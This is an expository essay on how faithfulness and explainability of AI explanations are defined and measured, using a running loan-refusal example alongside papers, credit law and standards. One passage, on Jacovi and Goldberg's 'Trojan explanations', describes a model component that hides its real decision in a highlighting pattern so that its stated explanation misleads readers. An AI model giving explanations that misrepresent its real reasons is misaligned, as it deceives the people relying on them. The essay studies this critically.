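Two of the best-known erasure tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*. They apply to explanations that pick out part of an input as the reason for the output. Let x be the input, R the part that the explanation names, and s the model's score for the output in question. Then:

comprehensiveness of R = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency of R = s(x) − s(R alone)

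Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when a researcher removes the named part. A large fall suggests that the model relied on that part, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when the researcher keeps only the named part. The score hardly falls if that part is enough to support the output, so lower is better.

In the loan example, removing a drawback means replacing it with a favourable value, and the scores come from the lender's table.

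| Reason given | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| High debt | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Low income | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 |
| Short history and high debt | 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Short history and low income | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
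| High debt and low income | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |

If the lender may give only one reason, short credit history scores best on sufficiency but worst on comprehensiveness, where high debt scores best. If it may give two, debt and income score best on sufficiency, so an explanation chosen by that measure omits her credit history. History and debt score best on comprehensiveness.

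The measures conflict because either a short history or high debt combined with low income is enough for the model to refuse this applicant. An explanation scores well on sufficiency if it contains one complete route to refusal, but it scores best on comprehensiveness if removing the features it names weakens both routes the most.

Explanations that give every feature a number need a different test. Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity, which treats the numbers as predictions of how the score will change:

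infidelity of φ = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a change the researcher makes to the input. The term φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the size of its change and adds the results to give the fall in score that the explanation predicts. The square brackets contain the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means every prediction was exact.

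Suppose a researcher removes the applicant's drawbacks one at a time. The attributions with zero infidelity are 0.30 for debt, 0.25 for income and 0.05 for history. If she removes the drawbacks two at a time, these attributions become 0.25 for debt, 0.05 for income and 0.45 for history. The applicant's credit history moves from last to first, although the model and the formula are the same. Yeh and colleagues showed that several established attribution methods each minimise infidelity for a particular choice of changes. They call the measure objective, and it is in the sense that the calculation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion once the changes are chosen.

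Despite these difficulties, researchers have used the measures to show that more plausible explanations are not always more faithful. DeYoung and colleagues assembled seven sets of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer, and used them to compare attention weights with LIME. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the human markings, scoring 0.42 against 0.28 for LIME and 0.26 for random scores. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, with 0.19 to attention's 0.13, and the two were almost level on sufficiency. LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven sets, while attention was closer to the human markings on five. DeYoung and colleagues described how best to measure faithfulness as an open question.

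### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two measures rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness do this with "short history" and "high debt". Shanklin and colleagues prove that each pair of measures among sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity conflicts in this way. Their proof uses an artificial model with four yes-or-no features and three explanations of one output. Each explanation ranks first on a different measure. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the conflict does not depend on the model behaving erratically. An auditor's choice of measure therefore partly determines which explanation passes.

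To locate the source of these conflicts, they write each measure as a "faithfulness functional" with three components:

- a set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs that the researcher will compare with the original;
- an assessment rule, which specifies what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- an aggregation rule, which combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging.

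The faithfulness of an explanation is A[ℓ(ω)], where ω runs over the comparisons, ℓ assesses each one and A aggregates the results. To calculate the comprehensiveness of the explanation "high debt", a researcher compares the application with a copy that has low debt, and counts a fall in the score as favourable. To calculate its sufficiency, she uses a copy in which high debt is the only drawback, and counts a score that stays high as favourable. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

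Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight measures conflict because faithfulness is "incompletely specified". It requires an explanation's claim about the model to be correct but leaves open what the claim is. They reject the explanation that researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because all eight measures share a standard of accuracy, which is to check explanations against the model's scores. They also reject the explanation that the measures capture the same quantity with different errors. Each measure defines a different quantity, so better measurement would not make them agree.

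The loan example supports them, because nobody can say whether "short history" is an accurate explanation until its meaning is settled. It might mean that her credit history was enough for a refusal, which is true, since it gives a score of 0.60 by itself. It might also mean that the refusal depended on her credit history, which is false, since she would have scored 0.85 without that drawback.

Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival conceptions is weaker. Their conditions on the functional admit only measures based on the model's scores, so the measures share a standard partly because of how they were chosen. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation would reject all eight measures. A stored table of the lender's scores would get the same marks as the network, though it computes nothing in a similar way. Jacovi and Goldberg's original definition,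 which refers to the model's "true reasoning process", seems closer to this stricter view. Shanklin and colleagues mention it as a possible rival and limit their conclusion to measures of attributions and selected reasons.

### The reasons in an American refusal letter

Watson notes that lawyers dispute how much explanation European data protection law requires. American lenders, however, have had a definite duty to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice stating its "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues use these notices to test whether a real setting can answer the questions that faithfulness leaves open.

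The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues the rule, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must give the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she cannot see how it relates to her creditworthiness. Here the rule puts accuracy ahead of comprehension. The CFPB also considers whether the reasons help the applicant, and advises that more than four are unlikely to. But the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, and may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

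Congress wanted the notices partly to deter discrimination, because it expected lenders who had to state their reasons to discriminate less. This deterrent depends on accuracy, since a lender that could hide a biased refusal behind an innocent reason would escape the pressure. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the regulation's "effects test" and declared that the underlying statute does not cover policies that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects, as its *12 CFR Part 1002* records. Shanklin and colleagues note that it left the notice requirement alone. From January 2027, banks in Colorado must also show customers the data that an AI system used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026).

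The case study concerns a procedure for choosing the reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed it, and the bank later tried to patent it. The procedure starts from the profile of an approved applicant, called the reference, and changes it into the refused applicant's profile one factor at a time. It does this in every possible order and averages how much each factor raises the score. The factors with the largest averages, known as Shapley contributions, go into the notice.

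With a reference who has no drawbacks, the method credits the loan applicant's debt with 0.28 of the rise in her score, her history with 0.26 and her income with 0.16. A notice with two reasons would name debt and history. (The bank's researchers work with log-odds, a rescaled version of the score, but the order here is the same.)

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark in this setting, because a notice is supposed to show people where they fell short of approval. One of the CFPB's sample methods compares refused applicants with those who scored at or slightly above the minimum. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published example used a much stronger profile.

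The choice of reference makes a large difference to the loan applicant. The approved person closest to the limit has a score of 0.40, and her only drawback is high debt. If she is the reference, debt gets no credit, because both women have it, while income gets 0.35 and history 0.15. The notice would then list income and history. Fixing both reasons listed in either notice would get the applicant approved, but with one notice she would try to pay off her debts, and with the other she would look for better-paid work.

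Factors that act together are harder to explain. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

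Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not solve the problem. If either of two drawbacks is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to have any effect. The lender's model behaves almost like this, so a longer credit history alone would lower the applicant's score by only 0.05.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports a reference near the pass mark but does not settle how to treat interactions. This seems right, and it means that two lenders with identical models might send the same applicant different reasons, and each could reasonably argue that its notice is faithful.

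### Does faithfulness depend on a purpose or an audience?

People who think faithfulness does not depend on purpose can point out that removing the applicant's debt lowers her score by 0.30 whoever is asking. Anyone can check this by running the model, and it would be true even if nobody could understand it. On this view, a purpose affects which question people ask but not the answer, and the conflicts among measures show only that a bare reason such as "short history" is too vague. The lender should instead give a full claim, such as "your short history would have led to a refusal even with low debt and a good income". Shanklin and colleagues themselves accept that judgements of faithfulness become determinate once someone specifies the claim and the comparisons.

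Jacovi and Goldberg reached a different answer within months of their first paper. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they describe the requirement of faithfulness as "vague and incomplete". They examine models that classify a text in two steps. A selector picks out some of the words, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably saw nothing else.

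But the selector could make the decision itself and pass it to the predictor through the pattern of highlighting, for instance by highlighting the beginning of a text for one answer and the end for the other. A reader would assume that the meaning of the words had mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it was possible, they trained another model to predict the decision from the pattern alone, without the words. For one system, this model was right 69% of the time on film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, but it barely beat chance on a set of medical texts. They do not claim that the predictors used the pattern, only that the accepted definition of faithfulness did not rule it out.

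A selector can also mislead with ordinary words. In an invented example, a selector classifies a film review as negative because the film is about Iran, which it associates with bad reviews, but passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor does rely on that word alone, but the reader still gets a false picture of why the system reached its decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a condition they call aligned faithfulness. An explanation, as its readers will interpret it, must accurately describe what caused the output. They also propose a system that meets this condition. It decides based on the full text, then selects some words and checks that those words alone lead to the same decision. Readers can safely treat the words as evidence for the decision, though not as everything that influenced it.

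*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) applies this condition to only one part of an explanation, the interpretation that someone gives to the evidence a method extracts from a model. It holds that the evidence itself has no inherent meaning. LIME's figure of 0.31 for debt is evidence in this sense, and only an interpretation of it, such as "debt mattered most", can be aligned with what people expect.

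The recipient's approval is still not the test of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that recipients want to understand how the system reached its decision, whereas explanations designed to be plausible serve to persuade them that the decision was right. They consider it an ethical problem to design systems for this kind of persuasion. In their view, a Trojan explanation fails because readers misunderstand what it reports, and making it more convincing would not help.

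The two answers are closer than they first appear because, under both, whether a claim about the model is true depends on how the model behaves. A purpose is harder to leave out. Even the eight rows of the lender's table allow 28 comparisons between pairs of applications. All of them are accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one belongs in a letter.

The audience matters for a narrower reason, because the wording has to convey the claim that the lender can defend. Full sentences help, and so would a published convention defining what a listed reason means. But an applicant who reads "length of credit history" without knowing the convention will probably assume, wrongly, that a longer history alone would get her the loan. The lender can still truthfully reply that her short history was enough by itself for a refusal.

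## Explanation as independent of any audience

Some philosophers think that whether a text explains a decision depends only on how the text relates to the decision. It can be an explanation even if nobody can follow it, just as a mathematical proof is still a proof if very few people can follow it. On this view, the lender's full calculations would explain why it refused the applicant, even though they would be useless to her.

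Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) give the most developed defence of this position in *What is Interpretability?* They argue that neural networks are already explainable, however complex they become, but that people lack a version of the explanation they can understand.

### Four theories and one medical network

Philosophers of science have debated the nature of explanation since the 1940s, and Erasmus and colleagues think AI researchers have wasted effort by starting from scratch. They apply four established theories of explanation to a neural network that classifies mammograms by breast density, which affects cancer risk. Its developers trained the 18-layer network on 41,479 images. When a hospital used it, its classifications matched those of experts 90% of the time.

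| Theory | What counts as an explanation | Applied to the mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A valid argument that derives an event from particular facts and at least one law | The weights, and the rule that the most probable category wins, serve as laws. Together with the numbers that make up one image, they entail its classification |
| Inductive-statistical | An argument from facts and a statistical law that makes an event probable | Details of the training process and the training images make it probable that the network's classifications are accurate |
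| Causal-mechanical | A description of the causal processes and interactions that led to an event | The image enters the first layer, and signals pass from unit to unit until the last layer produces a classification |
| New mechanist | A description of parts and activities that together regularly produce an event | The parts are units and layers, and their activity is signalling, which starts with an image and ends with a classification |

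In the loan example, a deductive explanation would list every weight in the lender's network, the applicant's figures, and the rule that the lender refuses any score above 0.5. Anyone who worked through the arithmetic would get a score of 0.90, and the refusal would follow from the rule. The applicant could not get through the list, but the theory does not require her to.

### Why complexity does not disqualify an explanation

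Erasmus and colleagues' main claim, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the thing it explains any less explainable. They defend it for each theory in turn. If someone replaces one law in a deductive argument with ten laws that jointly entail it, the conclusion still follows. Extra statistical facts may change an event's probability, but the argument remains of the same kind. Adding parts to a mechanism, even a million of them, does not stop it from being a mechanism.

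Falsehood can disqualify an explanation, but length and irrelevant additions cannot. Someone could explain why a spoonful of salt dissolved by saying that all salt dissolves in water and that a wizard had hexed this salt. Mentioning the hex makes the explanation worse, but the rest still explains why the salt dissolved. If the explanation said instead that only hexed salt dissolves, it would fail, because that is false.

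Erasmus and colleagues use the thesis to address a puzzle about trust. They argue that complexity reduces only how well people understand an explanation. The puzzle arises because many people believe that accurate systems have to be complex, that complex systems are less explainable, and that nobody can judge whether to trust a system without an explanation. Together, these beliefs imply that making a medical system more accurate makes it harder to trust.

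Philosophers who tie explanation to its audience object that a text that baffles everyone has not explained anything. Erasmus and colleagues answer that understanding an event requires having an explanation of it, but that people can have an explanation without understanding it, as students often do while learning. The objection therefore does not follow from the link between explanation and understanding, but it could still be right. Someone who defines explaining as helping a person to understand will say that the baffled student has so far received only true sentences.

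Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation is something a scientist or engineer states, and that its accuracy decides whether it counts as one. They also reject a more extreme view, that explanations are the mechanisms themselves rather than texts, which would make every network explainable simply because it exists. They think this view has little to do with what people want when they call for explainable AI.

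### Turning one explanation into another

If networks are already explainable, the remaining task is interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Interpretability, the ability to do this, therefore concerns a relation between two explanations, whereas most other writers use the word for a property of a model.

The lender's network shows how this might work. Its weights, with the pass mark of 0.5, entail all eight decisions in the table of scores. The sentence "The model refuses anyone with a short credit history, and anyone with both high debt and a low income" entails the same decisions but leaves out the exact scores. The points rule is an interpretation by approximation, since it gets one row wrong. An interpretation can also be local, meaning it explains only some of what the original explained. For example,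 "The model refuses everyone with a short credit history" covers four of the eight rows, including the applicant's.

Researchers can seldom reduce larger networks so neatly. They can convert a network into a decision tree that imitates it as closely as they like, but for useful networks the tree tends to be very large. They can prune the tree until people can read it, but this makes it less accurate. Erasmus and colleagues accept that a trade-off reappears here. They also point out that two equivalent explanations may not be equally easy to understand, just as a person may understand an English sentence but not its translation. Whether an interpretation succeeds therefore depends on who receives it.

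This brings the position of Erasmus and colleagues close to the understanding-based account in practice. Under both, the lender should send the applicant something she can follow, but Erasmus and colleagues would say the lender had an explanation before it wrote to her.

### Prasetya: a theory on which complexity counts

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, agrees with them about the four theories but adds a fifth, under which the indefeasibility thesis is false. This is the philosopher Philip Kitcher's unificationist theory, which holds that an explanation is better the more kinds of phenomena it derives and the fewer patterns of argument it uses. Newton's laws are the model case because the same few principles account for the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides. The patterns must also restrict what can fill them, because a pattern that fits anything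 would not unify the phenomena.

The mammogram network meets only the last requirement. Its pattern is strict, because only pixel values can fill the first layer. But its conclusions concern only breast tissue, and deriving them takes a separate premise for every weight. Joining these premises into one with "and" would not help, because Prasetya regards that as a logical trick. He concludes that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable, rather than whether they are.

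On this theory, complexity counts against an explanation whether or not anyone finds it hard to follow. Prasetya says unification brings an objective kind of understanding, which consists in organising beliefs efficiently. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, requires harder mathematics than Newton's law of gravitation, but this difficulty does not count against it.

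The theory is a poor fit for explainable AI, though, because it also penalises narrow scope. The points rule applies only to loan applications, so it would unify very little, yet anyone who can add up the points can use it to explain a refusal. The requirement for few premises is more promising. Prasetya accepts that a network could do better if its weights followed from a smaller set of principles.

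### Páez: the theories do not transfer

Páez wrote *Axe the X in XAI* largely as a reply to Erasmus and colleagues. He calls their thesis trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced an output, known or unknown, because every output has causes, and false if it means that someone can always state a true account of those causes. Erasmus and colleagues treat explanations as statements, so they need the second claim, and Páez argues against it for each theory.

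Páez's best argument is that a network's weights are not laws. Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive-nomological theory, required laws to be general rather than mere summaries of particular cases. "Every coin in this purse is a penny" may be true, but it does not explain why any one of the coins is a penny. Páez argues that a list of a network's weights is also a set of particular facts, about one artefact built for one job. This seems right as a reading of Hempel. The weights still entail the applicant's score, so Erasmus and colleagues could keep the deduction and give up the claim that it contains laws. They would then need another reason to call it an explanation.

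Páez makes a weaker argument about truth. Many settings of a network's weights can predict equally well, and Páez infers that nobody can verify which setting produced an output. But the lender's engineers can verify it by reading the weights from the file. The argument does apply to an auditor who can only submit applications and look at the scores.

Páez also points out that the inductive-statistical example explains why the network is usually accurate rather than why it produced a particular output. Knowing that a program usually recognises cats does not tell anyone how it recognised a particular cat. His objection to the two causal theories is that the signals in a network are numbers, so describing them as causes is only an analogy. The physical causes are in the computer's circuits, and a program may use different circuits each time it runs.

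He prefers the label "understandable AI" because of these objections. Although they disagree about the word, he and Erasmus and colleagues largely agree about what people are missing.

### The search for mechanisms inside networks

The four theories yield long explanations when the parts they describe are single units and weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for larger parts that do recognisable jobs, and try to work out how these combine to produce a network's behaviour. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, presents this work as an application of the new mechanist theory. Researchers divide the network into parts, find out what each part does, and may then rebuild the mechanism to check their findings.

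Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI did all three with InceptionV1, a network that recognises images. They traced how its early layers detect curves and found that simple filters combine into lines, which combine into curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same plan. The handmade curve detectors responded to test images much as the originals did. This is good evidence that the account was accurate, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. But the account covers only ten curve-detecting units in a network with more than five million weights.

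Rabiza also answers the objection that networks contain no real causes. He calls descriptions of networks "mechanism sketches" because they leave out the physical details that strict mechanists want. But the same network can run on different machines, and the physical details rarely matter to why it made a decision. Researchers can also change any part of a running network and observe the effect on the output, which is a common way to test for a cause.

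Even in Rabiza's account, researchers choose the parts partly because people can make sense of them. They stopped treating single units as the basic parts because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so a person can learn little from its activity. Researchers at Anthropic instead divided a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 "features", patterns of activity across many units. Individual features corresponded to concepts such as Hebrew text or DNA sequences. A human judge who did not know which were features and which were units found the features much easier to interpret. Rabiza adds that laypeople may still be unable to follow the result, since a mechanistic explanation can require technical training.

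Other papers include the same demand in their descriptions of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) defines the field's techniques as ways of "succinctly" explaining a network's behaviour. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field rests on a belief that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand, though researchers share no formal definition of one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that, without agreed tests, findings depend on human interpretation and may reflect a story that researchers have imposed on the network.

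Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to leaving the audience out. They count an explanation as valid if it meets four conditions:

- it concerns the network itself, and not the software around it;
- it refers to things that really exist in the network;
- it gives an unbroken chain of causes from input to output;
- it makes predictions that a test could prove wrong.

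None of these mentions a reader. They also require explanations to match what the network computes at each layer as well as its final output. A stored table of the lender's scores would fail this requirement, so it is stricter than measures of faithfulness based only on scores.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi bring the audience back in when they ask which valid explanation is best. Their answer depends on the concepts a person already has and on what she wants to do with the explanation. They also say that the field depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism. In its weaker form, it holds that people can understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour. The alternative is that networks rely on "alien concepts", which no explanation could convey to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the conjecture is true, but they say that researchers might have to change direction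 if it is false. Alien concepts would be no obstacle if explanation had nothing to do with an audience, because a correct explanation could include them.

### A complete explanation that nobody can read

The extreme case is a correct record of every step in a network's calculation for one input. OpenAI's older language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. A person reading one weight per second would need about 5,500 years to read them all, not including time to check the arithmetic.

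Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call such a record the "straightforward explanation". It meets all four of their conditions and is a formal proof that this input leads to this output, but they say it is not a good explanation. It is as complicated as the network, it predicts nothing new, and someone could usually change one of the weights slightly without affecting the network's performance.

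These faults do not depend on a reader, at least as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define them. They measure simplicity by the number of things an explanation refers to, the information needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They also recommend compact proofs, a method that uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain level. Running the network on every possible input gives the tightest guarantee but takes the most computing. A proof based on a correct account of the mechanism can take much less, but its guarantee is usually somewhat looser. A short explanation is valuable here because it reduces computing time, whether or not anyone reads it. When they wrote, nobody knew how to make the method give useful guarantees for much larger models.

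Ayonrinde and Jaburi value simplicity mainly as a sign of truth. That is reasonable when scientists are choosing between guesses about something they cannot observe directly. But anyone with a full list of a network's weights can run it and predict every output exactly, so no shorter account can be more accurate. Apart from saving computation, the reason to want a shorter account must be that people can use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say nearly this in their other paper, where they note that compressing a computer file makes it shorter without obviously making it easier to understand. They conclude that only compressions that help people understand are explanations.

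The record could still count as an explanation, because someone may later be able to read it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a language model that receives a network's weights as text and cannot run the network, so its task is like reading a program. Suppose a machine became good at this and could tell the loan applicant, in plain words, what the lender's weights implied about her. The list of weights would be unchanged, which suggests that it had explained why she was refused all along. A supporter of the understanding-based account can reply that the network became explainable to her only when the machine arrived, as a house becomes affordable when its buyer gets a pay rise.

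Counting the unreadable record as an explanation makes "explainable" almost useless as a requirement. The lender, like the owner of any other network, could call its network explainable just because it has the weights on file. Erasmus and colleagues would accept this, because they want people to demand interpretability instead, which still means demanding that somebody understand the decision.

The record is worth keeping even if nobody can read it. An auditor who has the lender's weights can run altered applications through the network to check any shorter explanation the lender gives. If she had only a clear letter, she would have to trust that it was accurate.

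## Definitions that combine several properties, and doubts about defining the term

Many researchers define explainability by more than one property, because neither clarity nor accuracy is enough on its own to explain a model's decision. For example, if a lender uses a model to reject a loan applicant, a clear letter about her job changes doesn't tell her why she was rejected if the model didn't use that information. Neither does an accurate list of the model's weights if she can't understand it.

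The simplest definition of this kind, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report from earlier work, requires two properties. It treats an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that must be both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. The letter about job changes is not an accurate proxy, and the list of weights is not comprehensible. The lender's points rule, which refuses anyone with two or more drawbacks, is comprehensible and matches the model in seven of the eight rows. The definition sets no minimum accuracy for a proxy, so it is unclear whether the rule qualifies.

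Barredo Arrieta and colleagues instead define an explainable AI as one that, given an audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". They started from a dictionary entry for "explanation" and added the audience because what is clear to one person may not be clear to another. Unlike the previous definition, theirs has no separate requirement for accuracy, though accuracy may still be implicit, since a false letter does not make the model's functioning clear. But the letter would seem clear to the applicant, so a researcher who tested the system by asking her would wrongly judge it explainable.

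### Three longer lists

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) require four things of an explainable system. It must give evidence or reasons for what it does. These must be understandable to their intended recipients, and must correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The system must also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. The first requirement sets no standard of quality, so the letter about job changes would meet it even if written in a language the applicant cannot read. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, because a lender can accurately explain a mistaken refusal.

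Their last principle, "knowledge limits", concerns the system more than the explanation. In their example, someone gives a photograph of an apple to a program that identifies birds, and the program should answer that it found no bird. The lender's model would break this principle if it had learned only from individuals and then scored a company. Even if the lender described that calculation clearly and correctly, the company would not know that the score was worthless.

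In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, Herrera (2025) proposes four dimensions for explaining language models: faithfulness, plausibility, truthfulness and contrastivity. An explanation is truthful if it agrees with external facts or with the source material. Contrastivity is how well an explanation method shows why a model chose one output over another.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) want systems that tell professionals why a recommendation makes sense in their work. They interviewed six home-care nurses and six AI experts. The nurses asked for concrete advice about the patient or task at hand, and none wanted to know how an algorithm worked. The experts worried that a language model might give them a fluent but false explanation. To address this worry, Meske and colleagues propose five criteria: plausibility, fidelity (their word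 for faithfulness), truthfulness, domain validity and actionability.

The table shows how the lender could violate each property.

| Property | Who lists it | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Phillips and colleagues | The lender sends the applicant every weight in the network |
| Faithfulness | All three | The letter blames job changes, which the model knows nothing about |
| Knowledge limits | Phillips and colleagues | The model scores a company, although it learned only from individuals |
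| Truthfulness | Herrera; Meske and colleagues | The letter cites a short credit history, but the lender has mixed up two people's files |
| Plausibility | Herrera; Meske and colleagues | The letter correctly says that her low income matters only because her debt is high, and she finds this absurd |
| Contrastivity | Herrera | The letter says that the model considered debt, income and credit history, which is equally true of people it approved |
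| Domain validity | Meske and colleagues | The letter treats applying at night as a sign of risk, which credit professionals do not accept |
| Actionability | Meske and colleagues | The letter gives her score of 0.90 and nothing that would help her decide what to do |

An explanation can be faithful without being truthful, as in the case of the mixed-up files. "The model refused you because of your short credit history" would correctly describe the model's reason but be wrong about the applicant's credit history. She still needs to hear it to spot the mistake. The lender could be both faithful and truthful by writing "our records show a short credit history".

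### The international standards

ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, have defined explainability in two documents. The earlier one, ISO/IEC (2022), is a vocabulary of AI terms. It defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand, according to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange. This definition combines accuracy with comprehension. It also requires limited completeness, since an explanation has to include only the important factors.

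A later specification on explainability, ISO/IEC (2025), defines it as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This definition makes the audience explicit and replaces "factors influencing" the results with "reasons".

A draft from March 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) shows why the second change matters. In the draft, an explanation can express either of two kinds of reason, a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies something that affected the decision. A justification is information sufficient for choosing the decision, whether or not that information actually affected it. If two job changes in a year were sufficient grounds for refusing a loan, the lender's letter might therefore count as an explanation, even though the model had no information about jobs. The draft uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for how well the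 outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions, but its definition of an explanation does not require any behavioural accuracy.

The published specification acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. It uses "explainability" as an umbrella term so that companies can apply its guidance to legal requirements, whichever word a law uses.

### When the properties conflict

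None of the three lists includes completeness as a separate item, but much of the difficulty arises because completeness conflicts with brevity. Phillips and colleagues point out that a detailed explanation may be accurate but of little use to some audiences, while a short one may be easy to understand but incomplete. They therefore propose flexibility in how people measure an explanation's accuracy. This allows a lender to leave out detail but does not specify how much.

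Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give further examples from credit scoring. A bank could list the hundred most important features for a rejected applicant when she only needed to know that an extra $200 of income would have got her the loan. Telling an applicant that she needed an income above $3,000 gives her a clear target but reveals a threshold the bank may want to keep secret. They add that the detail developers need may overwhelm users, while a simplified version may not satisfy regulators.

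How severe these conflicts are depends partly on the definitions. Herrera writes that a faithful explanation avoids simplification as well as fabrication. Taken strictly, this would make almost any letter short enough for a customer to read unfaithful. For Meske and colleagues, leaving out detail makes an explanation less complete but not less faithful, as long as what remains is true of the model. They also allow a coarser restatement if it preserves what matters to the decision and is labeled as approximate. They never allow reasons that the model does not support.

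When these properties conflict, Meske and colleagues would sacrifice detail, though less of it as the stakes rise, and they treat fidelity, truthfulness and domain validity as "non-negotiable". This is a useful rule, but an omission can mislead people as badly as a false statement. Suppose the letter truthfully tells the applicant that her high debt and low income were together enough for a refusal, but leaves out her short credit history. If she fixes the first two problems, the model will still refuse her because of the third.

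Martens and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a bank lists several changes that would have got a woman her loan but hides that she would also have got it if she were a man. Meske and colleagues leave it to domain experts and the organisation using the system to decide which factors an explanation must always include, so the bank would have a say in whether to disclose its own discrimination.

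Their rule also fails when a model has bad reasons. The pneumonia model that Watson described gave patients with asthma a low risk of dying. A faithful explanation has to report this, but an explanation with domain validity cannot present asthma as protective. Domain validity is useful here as a test of the model's reasons, but a hospital that required it of every explanation would never receive the explanations that reveal bad reasons.

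### Explaining why a review is fake

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar conflict in software that detects fake product reviews. The researchers first asked ten people how they recognise a fake. The interviewees distrusted very long descriptions, contradictions and repeated urging to buy, but trusted reviews that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified reviews and explained its verdicts in everyday language. They compared this with a separate classifier from earlier research, paired with a method that highlights the words most relevant to its output.

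They then showed 166 online shoppers both kinds of explanation for each of six reviews. For one review, ChatGPT's explanation was that the writer had described the product as both a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. The other explanation was the same review with individual words highlighted in colour.

Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (written explanation much better). The averages favoured the written explanations on all six measures, ranging from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. Many participants found the highlighting confusing or arbitrary, and one could see no connection between the highlighted words. Naveed and colleagues suggest this is because genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary. The highlighted words reflect statistical patterns the classifier learned, which may mean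 nothing to a shopper.

The preference was strong, but Naveed and colleagues did not measure how faithful either explanation was, so the study does not show that people preferred an unfaithful explanation to a faithful one. The two kinds of explanation also came from different classifiers. ChatGPT had instructions to be convincing and to use cues that people already trusted, so its explanations were likely to seem sensible whatever had led to its verdicts. Participants also had to say which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, which they had no way of checking. Their ratings of satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated, so both may largely reflect a general liking for one format.

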